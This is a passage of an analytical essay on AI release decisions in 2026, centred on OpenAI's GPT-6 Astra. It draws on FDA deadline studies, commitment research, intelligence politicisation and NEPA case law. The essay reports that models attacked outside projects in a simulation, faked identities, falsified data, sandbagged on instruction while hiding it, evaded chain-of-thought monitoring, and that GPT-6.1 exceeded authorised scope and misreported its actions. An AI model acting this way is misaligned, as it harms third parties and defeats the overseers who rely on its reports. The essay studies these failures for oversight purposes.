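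OpenAI still intended to release the model. Its announcement called Astra "upcoming", and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that the company was pausing some of the work but would eventually release the model. OpenAI had therefore publicly committed to releasing Astra before it knew how dangerous the model was. But it had not named a date, so it could spend longer on the safeguards without breaking a promise.

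### What OpenAI paused, and what its rules required

The August pause consisted of several pauses of different lengths. After AI agents taking a hacking test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. Smaller-scale work then resumed under tighter controls. OpenAI said that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident.

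The company held back some larger training runs for longer, but these were for future versions of Astra rather than the one about to be released. It restarted a large run on 28 August, six days before the release.

On 18 August, when OpenAI announced the two-week training pause, Axios reported that the company was also going to rewrite its safety rules. A company that revises its rules while applying them could make an awkward result disappear by moving the threshold. OpenAI didn't do that here, at least with the definition of Critical, which has the same wording in its statements of 7 August, 1 September and 3 September. The requirements that OpenAI and Axios described were also broadly consistent:

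| Date | Rating for hacking ability | What the framework required, as described then |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Critical not ruled out | Slower development until the right safeguards were in place |
| 1 September | Critical | Stronger safeguards during development and before release |
| 3 September | Critical | Safeguards for internal use as well as for the public launch |

The bigger change was from the 2024 rules, which required safeguards to lower a "high" score before a release. OpenAI now rates a model's abilities and its safeguards separately, so Astra went on sale with its Critical rating unchanged. Rating them separately is more honest in one way, since a filter doesn't remove the ability behind it. But the release decision then depends on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves a lot to judgement.

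OpenAI made the judgement itself. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, the company's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leaders decided. OpenAI published a summary of the report, without details that might help attackers.

### Twenty-seven days of extra work

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its August warning. In that time, and in the weeks just before it, the company added or expanded several safeguards and tests:

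- It encrypted Astra's checkpoints, restricted access to them and isolated risky work from other networks. Monitors could alert staff, who could stop a job.
- New Astra models had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before staff could use them. A period of restricted internal use followed.
- For customers, OpenAI added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and checks its actions when it uses tools. The monitor can pause or end a conversation.
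- Only a small group of testers could use the most advanced hacking features at first.
- Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, perhaps partly because it remembered them. OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently.
- A test based on the Hugging Face incident gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting target nearby that they were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous top model, attacked it in more than half of attempts, while Astra never did.

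Some of Astra's improvements did not come from the delay. Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests written to defeat its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI credited new training methods for the increase. It also attributed Astra's better behaviour to "several long-running alignment workstreams", some of which went back to the model's earliest training.

The customer monitor has gaps too. It runs alongside the model, so Astra may finish a harmful action before the monitor can stop it. For some requests from outside software, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot stop the work automatically.

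In the last few days before Astra's release, OpenAI announced its conclusion about the model's safeguards before it had finished testing them. On 1 September it said it believed the safeguards were sufficient for release and that it planned to make Astra available "soon". In the same post it said it was still carrying out a new round of attacks on them. By the launch two days later, OpenAI had found additional jailbreaks that got Astra to help write exploits. It had put fixes in place but was still testing them against new attacks. If the new round had gone badly, the company would have had to take back a public statement that the model was ready.

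OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses got it first so that they could fix vulnerabilities. But Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that wider access was due "in the coming days", which left little time for anything learned in the first stage to change the second.

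### What outside testers found

The most worrying result came from the UK AI Security Institute, which gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked outside software projects. It sometimes invented identities or made useful contributions first so that developers would trust it and accept malicious code. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra made such attacks in only 2 of 500 runs.

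All of this took place in a simulation, and Astra often suspected this. The result is much less alarming if Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that it was in a simulation. But the institute pointed out that other companies' models had wrongly called their surroundings fake before real incidents. The institute was still running experiments to settle the question when OpenAI released the model.

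OpenAI's own test had found no attacks on forbidden targets. Both results can be right, because the two tests used different temptations. On 9 September, OpenAI expanded its system card to stress that a zero in one test does not show that a model will behave well elsewhere, a warning that would have been more useful to readers on launch day.

Apollo Research had three days to test Astra, and for two of them it had fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was allowed to think. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence either way. It had reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February.

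OpenAI had postponed the release for almost four weeks, which gave it time to build safeguards. Apollo got only three days, which seems too little and did not allow it to reach a conclusion. This is partly excusable because Apollo tested a nearly final version that may not have existed much earlier. But OpenAI had not announced a release date, so it could have given Apollo another two weeks without disappointing anyone who was relying on one.

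Other testers had clearer results. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private teams looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. Gray Swan, which tests whether hidden instructions in web pages or files can hijack a model, estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time, down from 27%. SecureBio found that the model with its safeguards refused 83% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66%, but answered slightly fewer harmless ones.

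Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully protected target, but OpenAI's own experts had seen Astra break out of a well-protected browser after a total of 41 hours of work and take control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI therefore gave the model a higher risk rating than Irregular's evidence alone would have supported. This counts against the suspicion that developers always play down danger when they test their own models. However, a high risk rating also makes a product look powerful, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap" at the launch.

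### A step backwards that OpenAI accepted

Developers can catch some bad behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra, acknowledged that this had become harder. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to mention anything incriminating.

The UK institute found the same thing. It estimated that Astra could solve maths problems of about 31 minutes' difficulty without writing any reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute thought Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but ran out of time to test whether the model could do so while working as an agent.

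OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge and programming, and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes on the knowledge test and none on the programming test. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch such cheating if Astra tried it. A future model might therefore be able to stay below a capability threshold in a safety assessment by deliberately doing badly without being caught. However, Astra was told to cheat in these tests, and OpenAI found no sign that it could hide a long chain of reasoning inside unrelated text.

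OpenAI released Astra despite this because it thought the model was less likely to misbehave. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, the monitor found 34 serious problems with Astra and 73 with GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI identified those problems by judging the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less, so some of the apparent improvement could come from problems the monitor missed. The Hugging Face test is better evidence because it counted attacks rather than suspicious reasoning.

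OpenAI said it would not accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models behave well, but it gave no figure for the limit.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model was supposed to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help.

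The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported for the Associated Press that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent, but OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the scope a user had authorised and one on reporting the actions it had taken.

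Persistence was also the problem with the model OpenAI described in July. This time OpenAI's tests caught the problem before customers had the model, perhaps because the company had spent the summer building tests for this kind of behaviour. OpenAI had also promised, after the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025, to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch, and it appears to have done so with GPT-6.1.

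News organisations described the decision differently. Beaumont wrote that OpenAI was delaying the model, while *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cited a *New York Times* report that the company had scrapped the release. The difference became less important on 17 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days after the announcement. Customers who had expected a better Astra in October waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer. If GPT-6.2 grew out of the same work, OpenAI had in effect briefly delayed the model and renumbered it.

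### Why release one and not the other?

GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, so it was the more dangerous of the two by the measure that OpenAI's framework emphasises. GPT-6.1's known faults sound milder. Relative danger alone therefore cannot explain why OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1.

The kind of problem explains more of the difference between the two outcomes. When a model is too good at hacking, a developer can train it to refuse, block suspicious requests and limit who gets the advanced features without making the model less capable. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is harder to control, because harmless requests from ordinary users can trigger the problem. OpenAI has a monitor for such behaviour, but it had said on 1 September that monitoring cannot replace a well-behaved model as abilities increase.

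OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its being harder to monitor because it respected limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.1 respected limits less, so the company also could not use the same argument to release it unless it was much easier to monitor. This is an inference from OpenAI's stated reasons for the earlier release, but it fits both decisions better than severity does.

OpenAI probably also gave up much less by cancelling GPT-6.1 than it would have by holding back GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only 25 days, and on 29 September OpenAI used it to power Dots, its new always-on agents. GPT-6 Astra also had a usable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but as a new generation it had far more to add than GPT-6.1 did. OpenAI said that Astra surpassed Anthropic's best models, so holding it back would have given up a lead over a competitor.

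The numerical example at the start shows how much a predecessor matters. In it, releasing after an alarm from the short test was worth 8 − 13.6 = −5.6, so a developer that would lose 10 by cancelling released the model. Now suppose that an older model already provides 6 of the 8, so the new one would add only 2. Releasing after the same alarm is then worth 2 − 13.6 = −11.6, and the developer does better to cancel. The alarm now changes the decision, even though the test and the new model are the same.

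| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concerns | Critical hacking ability; reasoning harder to monitor | Worse than its predecessor at staying in scope and reporting its actions | Critical hacking ability; High for AI self-improvement |
| Best OpenAI model already on sale | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
| Plans before the decision | Release promised without a date | Launch planned for October | – |
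| Outcome | Released 3 September | Held back 28 September | Released 17 November |

The launch plans support the same conclusion. OpenAI had been telling the public since August that Astra was coming. The public seems to have learned of the October plan for GPT-6.1 mainly through reports that it had been cancelled, so the cancellation would disappoint fewer people.

Public scrutiny is a less convincing explanation for the cancellation, because OpenAI also released Astra under scrutiny, weeks after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 the day before its developer conference. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the next day, amid pressure over how people could abuse their AI models, so a cancellation was good publicity. The timing may help explain why the company talked about its decision so openly, but it doesn't necessarily explain the decision.

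EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for hacking. The previous Sol, released eight weeks earlier, had the lower rating of High. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the new Sol as its "go-to model for everyday work", so by November the rating that had made OpenAI slow down in August applied to a model meant for routine use.

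Unlike GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra also reached High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. That called for a new kind of safeguard, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on self-improvement among the system card's safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a section headed "Blocker Deception", so the company was still examining deception after the trouble with GPT-6.1.

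### Did the system work?

There is a good case that OpenAI's safety process was more than a formality. OpenAI had published its framework in December 2023, long before any model came near the Critical level, so it did not invent the threshold to suit Astra. When the tests suggested a problem, the company told the public within a day and paused some of its own work. It published outside findings that reflected badly on it, including the UK institute's simulated attacks and Apollo's refusal to be reassured by three days of testing. Most importantly, it gave up the planned launch of a model it wanted to sell.

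The opposing case is that OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, judged the safeguards and made the release decision. It promised to release Astra while it was still assessing the model, and it declared the safeguards sufficient while staff were still trying to break them. The UK institute and Apollo both said they had limited time, and neither had a veto. The White House knew about the August delay because OpenAI chose to mention it, and federal review of new models was voluntary.

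Both cases can be true, because a company can judge itself honestly for a while. GPT-6.1 is good evidence that OpenAI's tests could change a decision when the company had fairly little to lose by cancelling, but there is less evidence about what happens when it has a lot to lose. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra by a few weeks to repair it, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have cancelled the model if the repairs had disappointed. The company introduced formal review stages in November, though its own staff and leaders could still face the same conflict of interest.

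OpenAI's unstated limit on the decline in monitoring would be a good way to test this. If the company published that limit before training its next generation of models, outsiders could check whether it kept to the limit when a valuable release was at stake.

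## What research finds about deadlines and prior commitment

A single case like the GPT-4o launch can't show how much harm a deadline does on its own, because nobody can repeat the launch with an extra month of testing. Researchers have come closest to making that comparison with new medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved hundreds of them under fixed deadlines, some months early and others in the last few weeks, and years of use have since revealed many of the dangerous ones.

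### The review clock

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, FDA reviewers examine the results of its clinical trials and decide whether to approve the drug, for which patients and with what warnings. For the two decades before 1992, they had no time limit. Congress then let the FDA charge companies fees, which paid for more staff, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. It had six months to review a "priority" drug, usually one that improved on existing treatments, and 12 months, later cut to 10, for any other. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

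The FDA had to meet the deadline for nine in ten drugs or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. Finishing a late review did not help meet that goal, so reviewers had a strong reason to finish just before the deadline and much less reason to hurry just after it.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined the timing of FDA approvals for 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug that was still waiting. Under the six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in month six as in month four. By month eight, the likelihood had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak. Before the deadlines existed, approvals in month six had been unusually rare. For ordinary drugs, the peak came in month 12 when the deadline was 12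 months, and in month 10 after Congress changed the deadline to 10 months. That shift is hard to explain by anything other than the change in deadline.

Reviewers could have changed the timing of their decisions without making worse ones. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, had tested this with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). Among drugs submitted since the deadlines began, they compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at any other time. The 2012 paper repeated the comparison with 337 drugs. An odds ratio of 5.5 in the table means that the odds of a withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved near the deadline. A black-box warning is the most serious warning on an American drug label.

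| Later problem | Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008 | Carpenter and colleagues, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 (1.3 to 27.8) | 6.9 (1.5 to 32) |
| New black-box warning | 4.4 (1.2 to 20.5) | 3.3 (1.2 to 8.7) |
| Discontinued dosage form | 3.3 (1.5 to 7.5) | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.9) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, which for 2012 are calculated from the published standard errors. The intervals are so wide that drugs approved near the deadline could be slightly more likely to be dangerous or far more likely.

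### The FDA's objections

Three FDA officials, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, disputed the 2008 paper's data in the same journal. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reanalysed the data and stood by their conclusion. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote that the 2012 paper contained "several clear errors" and left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting the data and allowing for those explanations, they found no robust or statistically significant link between time limits and later safety problems.

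Because withdrawals are rare, a few errors can greatly change the result. An FDA team counted only 11 withdrawals among 219 drugs. If, hypothetically, reviewers had approved 73 of those drugs near a deadline, and 7 of the withdrawals came from that group and 4 from the other 146 drugs, the odds ratio would be 3.8. If two of the seven had the wrong approval date and belonged in the other group, the odds ratio would fall to 1.8.

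Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) studied the 219 drugs in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*. They used an internal FDA database, which should have made the dates more reliable, and found no link between the timing of a review and later withdrawals or boxed warnings. The FDA has an interest in there being no link, but that doesn't mean its records are wrong.

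A different team reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) covers 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 and found safety problems 1.9 times as often among those approved near a deadline (range 1.19 to 3.05). The team may have found an effect partly because it had more problems to count. Of its 123 safety events, 59 were official safety communications, which the FDA team did not include, and only three were withdrawals (HealthDay, *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics*).

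The most serious difficulty is that drugs weren't randomly assigned to be approved near the deadline. Reviewers can approve an obviously safe drug early, but will still be reviewing a worrying one in the last month. Drugs approved near the deadline might therefore have more safety problems even if reviewers assessed them just as carefully. One of the 2017 results is consistent with this explanation. Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half as many safety problems as the others, although they should have had more if speed alone were the danger.

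Carpenter's team tried to deal with this by comparing drugs for the same disease, and by matching drugs approved near a deadline with similar ones approved at other times. But researchers can match drugs only on what they can measure, and the data don't include reviewers' private doubts.

Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. Nardinelli was an author here too. This result and Carpenter's could both be right, though they are sometimes set against each other. The law added reviewers as well as deadlines, and the extra staff could have improved most reviews while the last-minute ones got worse.

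### The December rush

Some of the best evidence about haste comes from deadlines that no one formally imposed. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) examined the dates of drug approvals around the world. If approvals were spread evenly, about 8% would fall in December, but the share was 15% in the United States and 21% in their sample from Europe and Asia. No country that they knew of judged its regulators on output by the end of December, and the FDA's own reporting year ends in September. The economists concluded that regulators were trying to finish pending work before the holidays.

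Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs. American regulators also approved more drugs in the week before Thanksgiving, and those drugs had more reports of adverse effects in the United States. Regulators in China, Japan and South Korea had a similar surge in approvals before the Lunar New Year, but there were no Asian safety data to show whether the same was true of those drugs.

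Hard cases are less of a problem for this comparison, because December comes early in some reviews and late in others. The December drugs were also no more novel than the rest and had not waited unusually long, which suggests that regulators were not saving their hardest cases for the end of the year. Companies did not seem to be timing weak applications for a lax month either, since drugs whose formal deadline fell in December had no more adverse reports than others. In years when regulators made a larger share of their approvals in December, the drugs approved that month had even more adverse reports.

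Cohen and colleagues also estimated the number of deaths. American and European regulators approve about 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug collects about 1,200 adverse reports, so a 20% increase adds roughly 18,500 reports. About 7.6% of American reports involve a death, which gives 1,400 deaths a year. I would not rely on that figure, because a report records only a suspected cause. The 20% estimate is more reliable, though it also depends on reports that doctors, patients and companies chose to submit.

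A rushed review can do harm even when the drug deserves approval. Much of the work at the end of a review goes into the label, which sets out the dose, the warnings and the patients who should not take the drug. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, which Carpenter and colleagues cite, FDA staff complained of a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process" and worried about having too little time to consult the agency's outside advisers. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. Carpenter's team suspected that drugs approved just before a deadline skipped this step most often, but the evidence was statistically significant in only one of their two models.

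These findings don't show that the deadlines were a mistake. Patients who got a good drug a year earlier benefited, and neither Carpenter's team nor the economists could measure how much.

### Putting more money into a bad choice

Deadlines limit what assessors can find, and prior commitment could change what decision-makers do with the findings. In the classic experiment on prior commitment, reported in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, the organisational psychologist Barry Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play a company's financial vice president. Some chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research, while the others learned that a predecessor had already chosen. Staw then told each student that the chosen division had since done well or badly, and asked them to split another $20 million between the two.

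Students who had made the first choice themselves and then got bad news gave that division about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave it between $8 million and $10 million. Staw concluded that people invest more in a failing choice to justify having made it.

A more charitable explanation of Staw's finding is that a student who picked a division after studying the figures already had reasons to believe in it and might sensibly have expected it to recover. The finding has also proved hard to reproduce. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), Białek and colleagues tested 365 people and found no such effect. Their participants put more money into the more promising projects. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), partly supported Staw's finding.

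An obvious remedy for escalation is to have somebody else make the second decision. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support (*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*). Schultze and Schulz-Hardt got mixed results in 2022 when they tested whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation. The effect of changing the decision-maker may well be real in some settings, but it is too unreliable to explain any particular executive's decision.

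### Knowing in advance that someone will ask

People also think differently when they expect to explain themselves, and the effect depends on when they learn they will have to. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999).

In one experiment, Tetlock gave people the evidence from a murder case and asked how likely it was that the defendant was guilty. Some read the incriminating evidence first and others the exonerating evidence first. People gave too much weight to whatever they had read first if they did not expect to justify their answer, or if they learned that they would have to only after reading everything. Those who knew before they started did not show this bias. People told afterward did not go back and reconsider the evidence, since they had already taken it in with a first impression in mind.

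In another experiment, Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked people about contested political issues. People who expected to discuss their views with a stranger considered more sides of the question if they wrote down their thoughts before stating a position. Those who had already stated a position wrote thoughts that defended it. People who knew the listener's politics saved effort by moving their own views closer to the listener's.

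Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought only under quite narrow conditions. People must learn that they will be held accountable before they have formed an opinion, and they must not know what their audience wants to hear. The audience must be well informed, interested in accuracy and entitled to ask for their reasons, and it should care more about how they reached the judgement than about the outcome.

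That last condition now looks doubtful. It drew on work such as *Deescalation strategies*, by Itamar Simonson and Staw, which found that people judged on their reasoning were less likely to keep funding a failing product. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues could not reproduce this in 2021, even with materials very close to the originals, and a second experiment with a stronger version did not find the effect either. These results do not challenge the murder-case experiment, which dealt with when people learn that they must explain themselves.

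### When leaders press their analysts

Most of these experiments tested people individually. Joshua Rovner's *Fixing the Facts* (2011) is about governments, and offers a theory of when leaders press intelligence agencies to support them. In his account, the leader must have committed publicly to a policy, and people at home whose support the leader needs must oppose it.

A leader who has promised nothing can ignore an unwelcome intelligence estimate or change course. A leader who has made a promise but faces little opposition can tolerate some disagreement. A leader who has made a promise and faces substantial opposition has to win a public argument. Intelligence is unusually useful in that argument because opponents cannot see the secrets behind it, and a leaked estimate that contradicts the leader is unusually damaging for the same reason.

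One of Rovner's cases is the SS-9, a very large missile that the Soviet Union was testing with three warheads. In March 1969 President Nixon announced Safeguard, a system for shooting down warheads aimed at American missile silos, and many senators opposed it. His Defense Secretary, Melvin Laird, told them that the Soviets were going for a "first-strike capability", the ability to attack without suffering unacceptable retaliation. Laird's argument was much stronger if each warhead could be steered to its own target, since one SS-9 might then destroy three silos. The CIA's analysts did not think the warheads could be steered separately.

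The Senate's Church Committee later traced what happened. In June, Kissinger made clear to Helms and the Board of National Estimates that he wanted more of the evidence for separately guided warheads. The analysts added evidence but kept their conclusion. In September, the draft yearly estimate of Soviet forces called it highly unlikely that Moscow would seek a first-strike capability in the next few years. An assistant to Laird told Helms that this contradicted the secretary's public position, and Helms deleted the paragraph. The State Department's intelligence bureau put it back as a footnote.

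The case fits Rovner's theory well, and the assistant's objection is unusually direct evidence because it was about what Laird had said in public. The timing fits less well, because the Senate had already saved Safeguard on 6 August, with the Vice President breaking a tie, about a month before Helms cut the paragraph. Safeguard still needed funding every year, so the opposition still mattered, but Laird's office may simply have disliked being contradicted. The SS-9 case also supports the theory less than a new case would, because Rovner used it to develop the theory.

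Cambodia in 1970 shows a limit of Rovner's theory. The theory correctly implies that Nixon had little reason to apply pressure, since he had not yet announced the incursion when Helms held back the analysts' paper. There is no sign that anyone in the White House told Helms to do so. He held it back because he guessed how the White House would receive it, perhaps having learned from the quarrel over the SS-9 seven months earlier.

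### Betts's case for low expectations

Richard Betts, another political scientist, doubted that better procedures could prevent most intelligence failures. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that the worst failures usually happen because leaders discount a warning, and seldom because nobody had the information. The evidence before a crisis is usually ambiguous, and analysts who report that ambiguity leave leaders free to keep their existing beliefs.

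Betts also thought reforms have drawbacks that their supporters forget. If agencies are told to warn sooner, they raise more false alarms and leaders stop listening. An official whose job is to argue the other side will soon do it routinely, and colleagues will treat the objections as routine. He expected small improvements and thought governments should plan for being surprised.

The 2017 FDA team similarly concluded that the later problems were "not discernible during a pre-marketing review", in which case a longer review would not have caught them. The Iraq case also supports Betts's view, since the intelligence agencies learned a good deal between their 2002 estimate and the invasion but corrected very little.

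But the fact that some failures are certain doesn't mean their number is fixed. In the invented example at the start, the long test still missed a fifth of the flawed models, yet it was worth nearly five times as much as the short one. Betts's argument is also hard to test with a list of failures, because every failure seems to confirm it. The drug studies are more informative because they include the hundreds of approvals that went well.

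### How much of this applies to AI?

The finding most likely to apply to AI releases is that decisions cluster before a deadline and the last stages of work suffer, which can happen wherever busy people work to a fixed date. The closest equivalents of the drug label, which also comes at the end, are an AI developer's final safeguards and its account of what the model can do. OpenAI, for example, was still testing fixes for newly discovered jailbreaks when it launched GPT-6 Astra.

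Even if Carpenter's figures are right, the size of the effect can't be applied to AI evaluations. FDA reviewers read trials that took years and were finished before the review period began, whereas AI evaluators often have to produce their evidence during the evaluation window, so losing a week probably harms their work more. The FDA can also meet a deadline by rejecting a drug, but a company can meet a launch date only by releasing something. However, a developer can change a model's safeguards the day after release, while a drug is much harder to change.

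Tetlock's results plausibly apply to safety staff, at least in direction. An evaluator who learns before testing that informed outsiders will question the work should examine the evidence more evenly than one who learns this while writing it up. But staff at an AI company usually know that their leaders want to launch, and people in the experiments moved towards their audience's view when they knew what it was. The participants' jobs were not at stake, and it is unclear whether expertise would make professionals less likely to shift in this way or just help them argue better for the popular answer.

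Staw's experiment is a poor match for release decisions. His students already knew that their choice had failed and were deciding whether to spend more on it, while executives approving a release usually don't yet know how it will turn out. The worry about commitment doesn't depend on his experiment, though, since the developer in the invented example ignored alarms without any psychological bias.

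Rovner's theory is about leaders who need to win over a legislature or the public, so it applies better to government testers than to company testers. For example, it would predict that CAISI faces the most pressure after a senior official has publicly vouched for a model that Congress distrusts.

Researchers can't yet repeat the drug studies with AI models because there are too few models. If 5% of unhurried releases led to a serious problem and rushing doubled that rate, researchers would need about 435 releases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer if they counted smaller, more common problems, such as emergency changes to a model's safeguards in the month after launch, but developers would have to publish these.

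## Rules that require the assessment first

A rule can require an assessment before release, set its minimum length, require independent assessors, or give someone the power to stop the release. Most AI rules address the first of these and leave the rest largely to the developer. A company could announce its launch date before letting evaluators in and still comply with a rule that only requires testing before release.

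This problem arose in American environmental law decades earlier. In 2000, a federal appeals court ruled that an agency had done its assessment too late, even though the agency finished it before the final approval.

### The Makah whale hunt

Under the National Environmental Policy Act, signed in 1970, federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. Regulations from 1978 required agencies to start the study early enough that it would not be used to "rationalize or justify decisions already made". Until they reached a final decision, agencies also had to avoid steps that limited their choice of reasonable alternatives.

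The case, *Metcalf v. Daley*, was about the Makah, a tribe in Washington State with a treaty right to hunt whales. In 1995 the tribe asked for help to resume hunting gray whales after a break of about 70 years. It needed a quota from the International Whaling Commission, and in March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the agency responsible for whales, signed an agreement to seek one on the tribe's behalf.

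NOAA had not yet studied the hunt's effects. It published a draft environmental assessment in August 1997, after two campaign groups complained. It signed a second agreement with the tribe on 13 October and issued the final assessment four days later, finding no significant impact. The Whaling Commission approved a quota later that month.

NOAA argued that its assessment was timely because the agency had finished it before the quota existed. Two of the three appeal judges disagreed. They held that the agency had committed itself when it signed the first agreement and began carrying it out, and thought this had probably slanted the assessment. They told NOAA to suspend the agreement and start again with an evaluation "free of the previous taint".

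The judges also pointed out that NOAA could have made its promise conditional on the result of the assessment. An AI company could do the same by telling customers that a launch date depends on the safety findings and writing that condition into its contracts. A delay would still be embarrassing, but the company could act on a bad result without breaking a contract.

The third judge, Andrew Kleinfeld, thought that officials could favour a project while studying it, provided the study was sound. His objection is even stronger for a company, which trains a model because it hopes to sell it. It would be absurd to forbid a company from wanting to release its model, but a rule could reasonably forbid it from unconditionally promising to do so.

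NOAA's second assessment, in 2001, again found no significant impact. Another court decision required a fuller study, and the agency did not approve a limited hunt until June 2024. Restarting the process gave the whales' defenders another chance to object, but it made the Makah wait more than two decades and did not change NOAA's basic view.

### The American rules since 2025

In February 2025, after an order from President Trump, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality announced that it was withdrawing its environmental review regulations. The regulations, including the wording about decisions already made, ceased to apply on 11 April. The Act still requires the study, and individual agencies have their own procedures, but no single set of detailed rules now covers the whole government.

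The Supreme Court also made such studies harder to challenge. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided on 29 May 2025, opponents of an 88-mile railway in Utah argued that the government should have examined the effects of the extra oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Court ruled against them and told judges to give agencies substantial deference. It added that a flaw in a study does not justify cancelling an approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have decided differently without it.

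The Court did not overrule *Metcalf*, which was about when an agency does its study rather than how much the study covers. But it would now be harder to get an approval cancelled in a similar case. An agency that had made up its mind before doing the study could argue that a better study would not have changed its decision, even though the complaint was that it had decided too early.

Congress had become more worried about studies that take too long, and since 2023 the Act has generally allowed one year for a short assessment and two for a full one. Most AI rules that mention duration aim instead to give evaluators enough time, though the federal executive order of June 2026 sets only a maximum of 30 days.

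### Timing duties in Europe, California and New York

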